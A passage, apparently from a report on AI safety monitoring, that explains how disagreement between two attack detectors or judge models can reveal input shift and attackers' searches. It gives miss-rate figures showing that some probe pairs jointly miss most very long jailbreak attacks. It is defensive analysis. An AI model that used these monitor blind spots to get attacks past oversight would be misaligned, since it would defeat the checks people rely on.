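A second model can also be useful when it doesn't correct the first, because a rise in disagreement between them can show that the inputs have changed. People can notice this rise without knowing the right answers. In the wet winter, the share of letters that exactly one reader gets right rises from 0.7% to 5.2%, so the office would see the two readers disagree far more often.

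How well this works depends on whether the two models share a weakness. The miss rates that Kramár and colleagues measured set limits on how often two detectors can disagree about an attack.

| | Attention probe and Flash | Attention probe and averaging probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagree on short attacks** | 1% to 19% | 4% to 24% |
| **Disagree on very long attacks** | 82% to 94% | 11% to 13% |
| **Both miss very long attacks** | At most 6% | At least 87% |

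With Flash as the second model, the two detectors would disagree on attacks far more often once prompts became long. With the averaging probe instead, both would label nearly all of those attacks harmless, so they would rarely disagree.

When attacks are rare, even a good pair disagrees mostly on harmless prompts. Suppose 100 of a million very long prompts are attacks. The attention probe raises almost no false alarms on harmless long prompts, and Flash raises them on 0.7%, so the two disagree on about 7,000 harmless prompts and 82 to 94 attacks. Roughly one disagreement in 80 would be an attack.

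Disagreement between strong language models rises with their error rate, but more slowly. The three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested made more than three times as many errors on the safety choices as on the easier set. Given the correlations between their errors, two of them would disagree on about 16% of the safety choices, compared with 6% of the easier ones. A second judge would therefore expose only 28% of the first judge's errors on the safety choices, down from 40% on the easier set.

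An attack that gets past both detectors causes no disagreement between them, but the attacker's earlier attempts may. Testers needed 198,000 tries to find one serious attack on Anthropic's final system. If an attacker's earlier prompts often get past one detector and not the other, engineers may notice the search before it succeeds. Once people have labelled those prompts, engineers can also use them to retrain the model that missed them.
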